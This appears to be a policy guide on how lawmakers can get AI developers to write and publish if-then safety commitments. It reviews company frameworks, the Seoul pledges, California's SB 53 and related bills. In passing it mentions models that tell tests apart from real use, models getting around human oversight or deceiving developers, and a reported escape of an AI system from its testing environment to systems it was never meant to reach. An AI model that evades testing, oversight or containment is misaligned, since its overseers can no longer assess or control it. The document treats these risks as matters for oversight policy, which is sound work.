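# How Policymakers Can Encourage AI Companies and Safety Institutes to Develop and Disclose If-Then Commitments

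## What if-then commitments are and what policymakers can do about them

An if-then commitment is a pledge or rule about what an AI developer must do once a model becomes capable of something dangerous. If a model has capability X, the developer must have protections Y in place, and must delay development or release until they are ready. Most existing commitments are promises that companies wrote for themselves as part of longer documents called safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

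*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a September 2024 paper by Holden Karnofsky for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, explains the idea for newcomers. Karnofsky, who has worked at Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, credits the name to an earlier paper by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*. Part of his case is political. People who expect dangerous AI soon will expect such a commitment to produce real protections soon, while people who expect it late or never will expect little expense beyond testing. A legislature can therefore ask for commitments without first settling how dangerous AI is.

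### The parts of a commitment

In Karnofsky's example, capability X, the tripwire, is a model's ability to coach a malicious person, as an expert adviser could, through making and releasing a chemical or biological weapon that does catastrophic damage. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no deep expertise. The coaching must give that person a substantial chance of success, for instance more than 10 percent. Companies usually call their tripwires capability thresholds, though Google DeepMind calls them critical capability levels.

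An evaluation tests whether a model has the tripwire capability or is close to it. The ideal experiment would give one group the model and a basic laboratory, and compare them with a control group that had only search engines and textbooks. Nobody can run this experiment, because success would mean a real weapon. Testers use substitutes instead, ranging from laboratory tasks on a harmless pathogen to sets of biology and chemistry questions, which were the most common kind when Karnofsky wrote. Easy tests are mainly useful for ruling out the capability, because a model that does badly on basic questions would probably make a poor adviser, but one that does well may only have memorised the answers. A limit evaluation is the hardest practical test for a tripwire, and a developer should treat a model that passes it as possibly having the capability.

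Because all these tests are approximate, a commitment can include a buffer, so that the protections start when results come near the tripwire. There is now more reason to include one, because the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models more often distinguish tests from real use, which means testers could miss a dangerous capability before release.

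Protections Y are the mitigations, and the example has two. The developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from getting weapons advice. It must also store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, so securely that a terrorist group would be very unlikely to get them, because anyone who has the weights can undo the training that makes the model refuse such requests. A developer that cannot do both should not release or even keep such a model, which in practice means pausing development when the warning signs appear.

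Many commitments also have an escape clause that lets the company set its promise aside, usually because a competitor is not bound by a similar one. The clause addresses a real concern that careful companies will stop while careless ones continue. How much it weakens the commitment depends on its wording. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed a demanding version in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). A company must first exhaust the alternatives, including lobbying hard for regulation, and then tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it is going ahead and that doing so is no longer safe.

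In 2024, Karnofsky thought the best models had probably not yet reached his tripwire. But Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would meaningfully help novices seeking biological weapons.

### Where the idea came from

Anthropic published the first policy of this kind on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company described the policy's most notable feature as a commitment to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, set out the general idea. METR said a good policy covers the capabilities that would make it unsafe to continue, the protections needed, the tests that give early warning, the response if protections lag (including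 a pause), and how outsiders can check that the company is following the policy. METR credited much of the intellectual content to the AI researcher Paul Christiano, and thanked Karnofsky and Chris Painter for help with framing. OpenAI published its framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind followed in May 2024.

METR, which originated these policies, intended them for companies rather than legislators. It called them "a first step safety-concerned labs could take themselves" and expected that voluntary commitments would not be enough. A month after publication, it revised that passage because some readers worried that METR was offering company policies as a good substitute for regulation.

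### Karnofsky's advice to policymakers

In September 2024, Karnofsky suggested that policymakers encourage AI companies and government safety institutes to develop and disclose if-then commitments. Policymakers could offer companies "regulatory incentives" to develop their own. They could also use hearings, letters and informal meetings to ask both groups where their tripwires are and which commitments they are ready to make or recommend. He thought it was "likely too early to prescribe adherence to specific if-then commitments", but that practices might be mature enough to regulate in about two years.

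Karnofsky's advice against fixing *specific* commitments in law does not rule out a law that requires each company to write and publish some commitments. He did not say whether such a requirement counts as an incentive. In the same Carnegie paper, he argues that governments should eventually regulate developers more strictly than developers would regulate themselves.

His Carnegie Endowment biography discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. In January 2025, some months after the paper, he joined Anthropic's technical staff, where he helps shape safety strategy, as Mathews and Goldman (2025) reported in *Fortune*. Advice that companies should write the first rules benefits companies, which is a reason to test it against the two years of evidence since the paper appeared.

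### The Seoul commitments

Governments had turned the idea into a public pledge four months before the paper appeared. On 21 May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, Britain and South Korea announced that sixteen organisations had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, Mistral of France and Zhipu of China. Each promised to publish a safety framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France in early 2025.

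The text, which AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces, has every part of an if-then commitment. Signatories undertake to:

- set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable", explain how they chose them, and give specific examples;
- describe how they will identify and apply mitigations that keep risks within those thresholds;
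- follow explicit processes if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all";
- report publicly on how they carry all this out, and share with their home governments the details that are too sensitive to publish.

A company can define a threshold by a model's capabilities, but also by estimated risk, the safeguards in place or the setting in which people use the model, as long as it is possible to assess whether the model has breached the threshold.

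The Seoul pledge has no penalty, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes it as "voluntary pledges by self-selected participants". A signatory may change its approach if it publishes its reasons, and in February 2026 Anthropic loosened its own promise to pause. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) concludes that companies have set their thresholds ad hoc and with limited justification, which falls short of the explanation they promised.

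According to the UK Government, 27 nations also agreed at the close of the summit to develop shared risk thresholds, including for AI help with biological and chemical weapons.

### How many companies have published

*Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026) collected every public version of these frameworks and gives the latest count of companies that have published one, which is twelve. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs before the Seoul summit, Google DeepMind by four days. The South Korean internet company Naver and the American start-up Magic followed that summer. The other seven (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and xAI, the last with a draft) published in February 2025, the month of the Paris summit, which the Seoul pledge had named as its deadline. Zhu's count, published in September 2026, includes no companies that joined after that month.

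Companies published seven documents in one month, which is hard to explain without the deadline. No law yet required them to publish, but a public promise and a set date led them to do so. The timing doesn't show how good the documents are.

Ten of the sixteen original Seoul signatories have published the frameworks they promised. The six missing from METR's list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, include Inflection AI, Mistral, Zhipu and Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute. IBM summarised its existing practices and Samsung wrote a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither as a framework for severe risks. In July 2026, the nonprofit Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine leading companies, still found no published framework at Zhipu (now Z.ai), DeepSeek or Alibaba Cloud. The last two had not signed at Seoul. The index urged Mistral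 to publish a full framework. Policymakers outside the United States may well find that the companies closest to home have published no framework.

### Safety institutes

Karnofsky also wanted policymakers to encourage safety institutes, which are government bodies that test advanced AI and advise on its risks. Britain and the United States both announced one in November 2023, the month Bletchley Park hosted the first AI summit. At the Seoul summit, ten countries and the EU agreed to build a network of them, as the law firm Freshfields noted. Karnofsky hoped the institutes would publish non-binding guidance on which commitments developers should adopt. The guidance would be more ambitious than anything the companies had volunteered, so that the public could compare the companies' choices with it. The early American plan could have accommodated such guidance, since it included guidelines for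 evaluations and mitigations.

The British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and in June 2025 the US Commerce Department turned its own into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both dropped "safety" from their names, in favour of national security in Britain and of standards and industry in the US. Officials who ask either body to recommend tripwires will do better to frame the request in those terms.

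### The levers, from weakest to strongest

Policymakers' options range from asking a company questions to ordering it to act. They are listed below by how much a company loses if it refuses.

Asking is the weakest option. A legislator can ask a company about tripwires in a hearing, letter or meeting, and a company that declines to answer risks some embarrassment. This requires no majority or budget, so a single legislator can start immediately.

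Negotiating goes further because it produces a promise that others can hold the company to. The main example is the Seoul commitments, though the White House had obtained an earlier set of voluntary commitments in July 2023. Breaking such a promise damages a company's reputation, but six of the sixteen Seoul signatories seem to have judged that damage acceptable.

Policymakers can reward companies for having if-then commitments. For example, a government buying AI services might favour bidders that have published a framework. A company can still decline to make a commitment, but it forgoes the benefit. Rewards of this kind are the most straightforward reading of Karnofsky's "regulatory incentives".

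A disclosure duty legally requires a company to write and publish a safety framework, but lets the company choose its contents. Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as SB 53 has imposed this duty on large frontier developers, meaning companies that train models using more than a set amount of computation and have annual revenue above $500 million. A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. In the EU, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must also maintain a framework and send each update to the EU's AI Office. Companies covered by either set of rules would now break them by refusing to have a framework, but they can comply with a weak framework as easily as with a strong one.

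The strongest lever is a prescriptive mandate, which legally requires companies to adhere to particular tripwires or mitigations set by government. Karnofsky thought such mandates premature, and American states have mostly avoided them. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as much narrower than SB 1047, the 2024 bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the Center for Strategic and International Studies likewise found that, across the states up to June 2026, the most pro-regulatory bills stalled, while modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law.

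Governments can also stop a model even if no one has written down a tripwire. The Future of Life Institute reports that in June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend its newly released model Fable 5 within days, under an export-control directive that cited national security.

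## Specifying what a company should disclose

A company can respond to a request for if-then commitments with commitments so vague that nobody could show it had broken them. To get commitments that can be checked, a policymaker has to list the items the company must include and say how precise each one should be.

Officials should also ask which document contains a commitment, because leading companies now keep more than one. In May 2026 OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet Californian and EU rules, but it kept its older Preparedness Framework, which includes practices that go beyond the law. According to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic also deals with SB 53's legal definitions in separate compliance documents. A commitment that appears only in the voluntary document may be harder to enforce, so officials should request both documents and a list of the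 differences.

### The threat behind the tripwire

The company should explain what harm it expects if a model crosses the tripwire and nobody acts. Early frameworks mostly skipped this step. Karnofsky (2024), in *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, observed that companies had published tripwires without explaining how they chose them. He didn't blame them, since thorough research might have taken years, but he proposed five criteria for a good tripwire:

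1. There is a plausible account of how a model with the capability, if widely released without special protections, would add to the risks society already faces.
2. Reducing that risk could take difficult protections. If a cheap fix exists, the company can apply it as soon as the risk seems at all plausible, and needs no if-then commitment.
3. Without those protections, the potential damage is very high. Karnofsky looked for a "nontrivial" likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a "substantial" likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion.
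4. The description is specific enough to guide the design of a limit evaluation.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

The damage criterion rules out the most candidates, because damage has to stay high even after society reacts. AI-assisted fraud may fail it, since early cases would push banks to improve their defences before losses grew very large. For scale, Karnofsky cites an estimate of $10 billion in damage from NotPetya, a 2017 ransomware attack, and United Nations figures of trillions of dollars in output lost to COVID-19. He doesn't say what probability counts as "nontrivial" or "substantial", so a company using his criteria would have to choose one.

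He ended up with six candidate tripwires: two for chemical and biological weapons, two for cyberattacks, one for persuasion and one for automating AI research. He thought the case for very high damage was probably weaker for the cyber tripwires than for some of the others.

Companies should also define "catastrophic", because readers can't tell from the word alone how much harm a company has in mind. In a template for safety frameworks, METR suggests thousands of deaths or billions of dollars of damage. For new kinds of weapons, Anthropic means events comparable to COVID-19 or worse. In dollars, the two definitions differ by a factor of roughly a thousand.

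### The wording of the tripwire

Karnofsky's tripwire for weapons advice shows how specific a good description must be. It defines who gets the help (a malicious person with a college education but no deep expertise), how good the help is (as good as a human expert's), and what the person could then do with it ("produce and release" a weapon capable of catastrophic damage). The notes to his earlier Carnegie Endowment paper give illustrative figures of about $50,000, six months and a better than 10 percent chance of success, which anyone making a commitment can adjust to their own tolerance for risk.

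How much the model has to contribute depends on the person's starting point. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* compares an actor's money, skills and equipment to a partly built ladder, to which AI adds the missing rungs. Karnofsky's amateur needs many more rungs than a trained biologist with a laboratory. Because the tripwire specifies "produce and release", a model that helps with only one step of the attempt has not crossed it.

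The example meets all five criteria reasonably well. Few people have the necessary expertise, and fewer still would want to use it this way, so a model that supplied it would greatly increase the number of people able to attempt an attack. The protections are difficult to put in place, the damage could reach trillions of dollars, testers can approximate the task safely, and in 2024 the capability seemed near enough to prepare for. Karnofsky adds that the risk depends on society's other defences, such as controls on DNA synthesis. A company should therefore say which of those defences it is relying on.

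The table compares his version with OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds. OpenAI's wording comes from version 2 of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), as quoted in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, and Anthropic's comes from its July 2026 policy.

| | Karnofsky | OpenAI, "High" threshold | Anthropic, non-novel weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets help | College education, no deep expertise | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Individuals or groups with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree |
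| Money and time | About $50,000 and six months | No figure | No figure |
| Amount of help | As much as a human expert would give | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" | "Significantly help" |
| What they achieve | Produce and release | Create | Create or obtain, and deploy |
| Chance of success | Above 10 percent | No figure | No figure |
| Scale of harm | Plausibly catastrophic | "Known" threats, no scale | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages", no figure |
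| Point of comparison | People with search engines and textbooks but no model | Tools available in 2021 | None given |

OpenAI's wording doesn't specify how many novices would have to succeed, and *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that it could mean 0.01 percent of them or all of them. But OpenAI gives a fixed year for comparison, which is a strength. If a company instead compares each new model with the tools available at the time, those tools include last year's models, and a series of small improvements could add up to a dangerous capability without any single model appearing to add much. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework, so officials should check whether the new version keeps the comparison year.

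Anthropic's wording covers deployment of the weapon as well as its creation, but gives no comparison year or odds. The company is more precise in its separate threshold on novel weapons, where it describes a team that has millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading programmes but would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The footnotes to that threshold also give 2023 as an example of a comparison year for AI models. A policymaker can reasonably ask for the same detail on non-experts.

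A company should also say whether a forecast can trigger the tripwire. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is met if, among other conditions, the company observes *or expects* a doubling in the pace of AI progress. On 10 November 2026, it told prospective shareholders that it had met this threshold, based on expected future models and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that, according to a document dated one day earlier, Anthropic did not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. Both statements can be true, but an official who read only one would have got the wrong idea.

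### The evaluation and its safety margin

Phrases such as "significantly help" become testable once the company describes its limit evaluation. For Karnofsky's tripwire, this could be a trial, feasible within a year or so, in which the model guides an amateur through all of a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Testers can then design cheaper tests using tasks that a model would have to manage to pass the limit evaluation. A model that fails those tasks would probably fail the full trial too.

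The success rate set in the tripwire determines how large the trial has to be. Suppose the tripwire is 10 percent, and thirty amateurs use the model and all fail. If the true chance of success were 10 percent, this would happen only about 4 percent of the time, so the result is fairly good evidence that the model falls short of the tripwire. For a 1 percent tripwire, testers would need roughly 300 amateurs for similar confidence. These conclusions assume that the safe task is as hard as the real one and that the participants try as hard as a real attacker would.

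The company should publish the test result that would trigger its protections and say how hard its testers worked to get the model's best performance. A model can look harmless because nobody gave it the right prompts, tools or extra training. In October 2024 Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques of this kind, though it thought it was unlikely to have seriously underestimated its models.

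The safety margin is harder to specify. Anthropic's first policy called for a sixfold buffer, so that tests would give warning well before models had scaled up enough to reach a threshold. A year later the company reported that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish that buffer, and that it had finished one round of testing three days late. It then replaced the fixed buffer with informal estimates and lengthened the testing interval from three months to six. Anthropic argued that the science was too immature to support a precise buffer, which may well be true. But the company could report these shortfalls only because the original policy set numerical requirements.

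A company that can't defend a numerical margin can promise to act when its tests no longer rule out the capability. OpenAI did something like this in 2026 when it announced that it could not rule out "Critical" cyber capabilities in its model Astra. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed on 1 September, after more testing, that the model met the threshold. Policymakers should ask whether a company's commitment requires the protections as soon as it cannot rule out the capability, or only after tests confirm it.

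### The mitigations

Each tripwire needs its own mitigations, and the company should describe what they must achieve and whom they must stop. A red team (people who try to break the protections) can check whether a determined user can get weapons advice. The research organisation RAND has published guidelines on the security needed to stop different kinds of attacker from stealing a model's weights, so a company can name the level it will meet.

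Anthropic's policy contains both promises and aspirations. At its non-novel weapons threshold, Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing "ASL-3" protections, including filters at least as robust as the first version it deployed. Outsiders could in principle test new filters against that minimum. The policy also recommends a more demanding standard for the whole industry, which is a strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause catastrophic harm. Anthropic expects to meet this standard continuously but does not guarantee it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the previous policy presented some of these industry recommendations as commitments Anthropic would keep on its own. A policymaker can ask the company to mark each mitigation as a promise, an expectation or a recommendation.

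OpenAI promises safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, according to *OpenAI says it may adjust its safety requirements* (2025). The company should disclose who judges what is sufficient, and by what test. It should also say what it will delay if the safeguards aren't ready, because without a delay the commitment has no consequence.

### Who decides

The framework should state which role decides whether a model has crossed a tripwire and whether the protections are good enough, who can overrule that decision, and when outsiders see the evidence. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision on each Risk Report, the company's regular public assessment of its models. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body. Approval from those two bodies is required only when the case for going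 ahead relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already creating the risk.

It matters who decides, because competent people can disagree about the same evidence. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from its mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed an early-warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the date it was assessing. A review this late can improve the next decision but can do little about the one it examines. Anthropic says it will try to move towards completing outside reviews before the board and trust consider a report.

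### Models used only inside the company

A commitment that takes effect only at public release does not address the danger that thieves will steal an unreleased model, or that the company's own staff will use it to speed up AI research. OpenAI requires safeguards for systems with "High" capability before they are deployed, and for systems with "Critical" capability during development as well. An official should ask whether "deployed" includes use by employees.

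Anthropic reports on some internal models, including any it uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research. Its reporting rule covers models that could pose significantly greater risks than earlier ones from automated research or from AI systems acting against their developers' intentions. The rule does not mention weapons advice, so a model that posed only that risk could go unreported while it remained in-house. Anthropic has 30 days to publish an analysis after it *determines* that a model qualifies. Outsiders could more easily check a deadline that ran from the model's first internal use.

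### The escape clause

The company should describe what event would release it from its commitment, what evidence it would need, and whom it would tell. Karnofsky's sample clause lets a company stop following its commitments if a developer that isn't following similar ones is close to building more capable models.

Anthropic's current policy promises a delay in only two situations, both involving models that cross its threshold for automated AI research. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors at that level can make a strong case that they have contained catastrophic risk, and its own protections fall short of theirs. If the evidence is unclear, the policy requires no delay, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell. It says it would strongly consider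 pausing in other cases too. Officials should ask any company with such a clause which situation it believes it is in today. They should also ask Anthropic whether the November announcement about its research threshold activated these promises, since the policy applies them to particular models and the announcement was based on expected models.

OpenAI's 2025 update allowed it to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system. Policymakers should ask how OpenAI would establish that a rival had done so, and whether it would announce the change before relying on it.

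### How the company announces revisions

Safety frameworks change often. According to Anthropic's list of versions, the policy in force at the start of December 2026 was the fifth version that year. The company promises to publish each new version, with a log of changes, by the day it takes effect. For most versions it also provides a redline, a copy with the changes marked. But as of May 2026, the list had no redline for the February rewrite, which loosened the promise to pause. A redline of a complete rewrite would be hard to read anyway, so for changes that large, a table listing each old commitment and whether it survived would be more useful.

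Changes to a tripwire deserve particular attention when models are approaching it. Anthropic reworded its automated-research threshold in April and again in July, four months before announcing that the threshold had been met. The July revision specified that AI-driven acceleration would not count if overall progress stayed constant or slowed. Such a change may be reasonable, since the company says the threshold has been hard to define. As a simple safeguard, policymakers could require a company to say, with each revision, whether any existing model would have crossed the old tripwire.

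### What can stay confidential

Some details should stay private. Published test questions can end up in training data, so later models pass from memory, and a detailed account of security measures would help anyone trying to steal the weights. Test materials about weapons can themselves be dangerous. But a company has little reason to withhold the wording of the tripwire, the test result that triggers action, the standard the protections must meet, the decision-maker or the escape clause, because none of these risks applies to them.

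A company can handle sensitive material by publishing a redacted version. Anthropic says it will disclose that each redaction exists and try to give a brief reason for it. The permitted reasons include legal duties, intellectual property, public safety and privacy, but the list is open-ended, and "intellectual property" could cover a great deal. A policymaker's disclosure request could set a fixed list of permitted reasons and ask for a reason for every redaction.

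Readers also need an independent reviewer to tell them whether the redactions matter. METR received a private version of Anthropic's August report along with other non-public data. Anthropic could remove non-public information from METR's published review, but METR had the right to say whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing information. Anthropic's policy requires such a review only if the report both covers a model past the automated-research threshold and has significant redactions, though the Long-Term Benefit Trust can request one at other times. Since Anthropic itself judges whether a model is past the threshold, a policymaker may prefer a review of every redacted report.

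The other way is for the company to file the full document confidentially with a government body and publish a shorter version. This suits details of security measures that even a friendly reviewer shouldn't have. The public learns nothing if nobody reads the filing, so the government body should confirm that it has examined the full version and state whether the withheld material supports the company's public conclusions.

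### Checklist for a disclosure request

Ask the company to state:

- which document contains the commitment, and how it differs from any document written to comply with the law;
- how the harm behind each tripwire would come about, and how large it could be in deaths or dollars;
- whom the model would be helping, with what education, money and time, and through which steps;
- what chance of success counts as crossing the tripwire, and compared with the tools of which year;
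- whether a forecast can trigger the tripwire, or only a finding about a particular model;
- the limit evaluation, the cheaper tests that stand in for it, and the result that triggers protections;
- how hard testers tried to bring out the model's full ability, and what happens when they cannot rule the capability out;
- the mitigations for each tripwire, which attackers they must stop, who tests them, and what the company will delay if they aren't ready;
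- who makes the decision, who can overrule it, and when outsiders see the evidence;
- which internal models the commitment covers, for which risks, and how soon after first use the company will report on them;
- what would activate the escape clause, who must approve its use, and whom the company will tell;
- how it will announce revisions, and whether any existing model would have crossed the old tripwire;
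- where it has redacted the public version and why, who has seen the full version, and whether that reader thinks the gaps affect the conclusions.

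## Writing a law that makes companies publish their commitments

A company can decline every item on that checklist because a request has no legal force. A disclosure law requires the company to publish its commitments and exposes it to a lawsuit if it doesn't follow them. California enacted the first American law of this kind, SB 53, in 2025. Legislators in New York, Illinois and Congress have since borrowed heavily from it, so anyone drafting a similar law will probably start from its text and should know its weak points.

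### Where California's law came from

After vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, which published its final *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of SB 53, the group drew on empirical research, historical case studies and modelling, and the bill attempts to implement the group's recommendations. The analysis calls this a "light-touch approach" that relies on transparency to hold the largest developers accountable.

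The legislature explained its reasons in the law's opening findings, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). The major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but some reported too little or too inconsistently, so the legislature made reporting mandatory. The government would also learn about dangers that a company had not chosen to publish, through incident reports and from protected whistleblowers. The legislature wrote that safety would depend on developers "taking due care" as well as on disclosure, and that smaller companies' models might need further legislation later.

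Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that supporters see the law as a critical first step. On this view, companies describe what they do, officials learn which practices work, and a later legislature decides what to require. The law fails at that purpose if the frameworks companies publish contain too little for officials to learn from.

### How the duty works

Suppose a company had $600 million in revenue last year and has just begun training a model that will use 2 × 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. SB 53 covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, and it applies from the start of training. Because the company and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, it is also a large frontier developer and must have a safety framework. With revenue of $400 million, it would only have to publish a basic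 report on each release, make honest statements about catastrophic risk, and report incidents. A well-funded start-up with a powerful model and few customers therefore does not need a framework.

The company must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework has to describe how the company approaches ten topics:

- using national, international and industry standards;
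- defining its tripwires and assessing whether a model has reached them;
- applying mitigations based on those assessments;
- reviewing the assessments and mitigations before it releases a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- using outsiders to assess risks and mitigations;
- updating the framework;
- securing unreleased model weights;
- responding to serious incidents;
- making sure its staff carry the framework out;
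- managing risks from internal use, including a model that gets around human oversight.

The law also defines "catastrophic", a term that companies otherwise define very differently. A single incident must cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committed a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded control.

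But the company only has to describe "how" it approaches each topic, and the law sets no particular standards for the disclosures, according to the California State Assembly's analysis. The list doesn't require the company to name the test result that triggers its protections, say what it will delay, or disclose an escape clause.

The company must publish a transparency report by the day it releases a model. The report summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. For models it uses internally, the company sends summaries of its risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its choosing. The public cannot obtain these summaries under state public-records law.

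The company must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury, so a company would not have to report the theft of even its most dangerous model until someone was hurt.

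The company must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and a justification. It may redact its publications to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

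The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management of that risk, or whether it follows its framework. Statements made reasonably and in good faith are exempt. The company also may not silence or punish employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents when they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority, or certain people inside the company. The list does not include journalists. A large developer must run an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report, and share reports with its officers and directors every quarter. If an employee shows that a report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

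Only the Attorney General can sue for penalties, which depend on severity and can reach $1 million per violation. They apply to a missing or non-compliant document, a prohibited statement, an unreported incident, or a failure to follow the framework. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that skips its release report faces no fine under it.

Critics can fairly object that nobody checks any of this. SB 53 does not include third-party audits, although earlier Californian proposals did, as Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* notes. The Attorney General will mostly learn of a broken promise from an employee, an incident report, or an outsider who notices a contradiction between documents. The law is still a change, because companies could previously withdraw their frameworks at will, or ignore them without breaking any law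 aimed at AI safety.

### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's law ended up close to California's. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on condition that lawmakers would amend it. She had reportedly threatened to replace the whole text with California's or veto it, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), and the compromise took much of its wording from SB 53. Hochul signed the amendments on 27 March 2026. They replaced a test based on computing costs with a $500 million revenue threshold and lowered the penalties, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). The main difference is that New York's Department of Financial Services gets broad powers to make and enforce rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency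 and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

Illinois's SB 315 requires a developer to hire an independent third party every year to audit its compliance. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as the law's most significant step beyond the other two states. The state senate passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 in May 2026 (*Illinois Advances AI Safety Bill With New Oversight Requirements*, 2026), and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Most of the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audits start a year later, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Wilson Sonsini (2026) says the framework requirement also starts at the later date.

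US Representatives Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. Its provisions on frontier models became a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which they and four colleagues introduced on 23 July. In early September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* still listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. On 17 September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that no AI bill that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

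The table uses the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced, because that text replaced the June draft on these points.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended | Illinois, SB 315 | Federal FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | In force from 1 January 2027 | Mostly in force from 1 January 2027 | Bill, not law |
| Who needs a framework | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with annual revenue above $500 million | Same revenue threshold | Closely follows California | Same computing threshold, with revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years |
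| Audits | None | None | Yearly, on compliance, from 2028 | Yearly, on compliance; for the largest developers, also on adequacy, at least every six months |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to people | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger to people |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | Lower than in the law as first signed | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million per violation per day |
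| Rules and enforcement | Attorney General enforces | Department of Financial Services makes rules and enforces, alongside the Attorney General | Attorney General enforces | Commerce Department makes rules; federal and participating state attorneys general enforce |
| Effect on other governments' rules | Blocks new local rules on catastrophic risk | State may accept equivalent federal incident rules | Blocks local AI regulation | Blocks state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports |

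The federal bill has the best coverage test because it counts a company's spending as well as its revenue. A start-up that has spent $1 billion on AI in three years needs only modest revenue to be covered.

The bill also counts any unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or any loss of control over the model, as a reportable incident, even if nobody is injured. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, gave an example in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a statement published by the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. She said an advanced AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment that same week and reached systems it was never supposed to touch. The federal definition would probably cover such an escape. California's would probably cover it only if it caused serious harm or the model had deceived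 its developer in a way that showed a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

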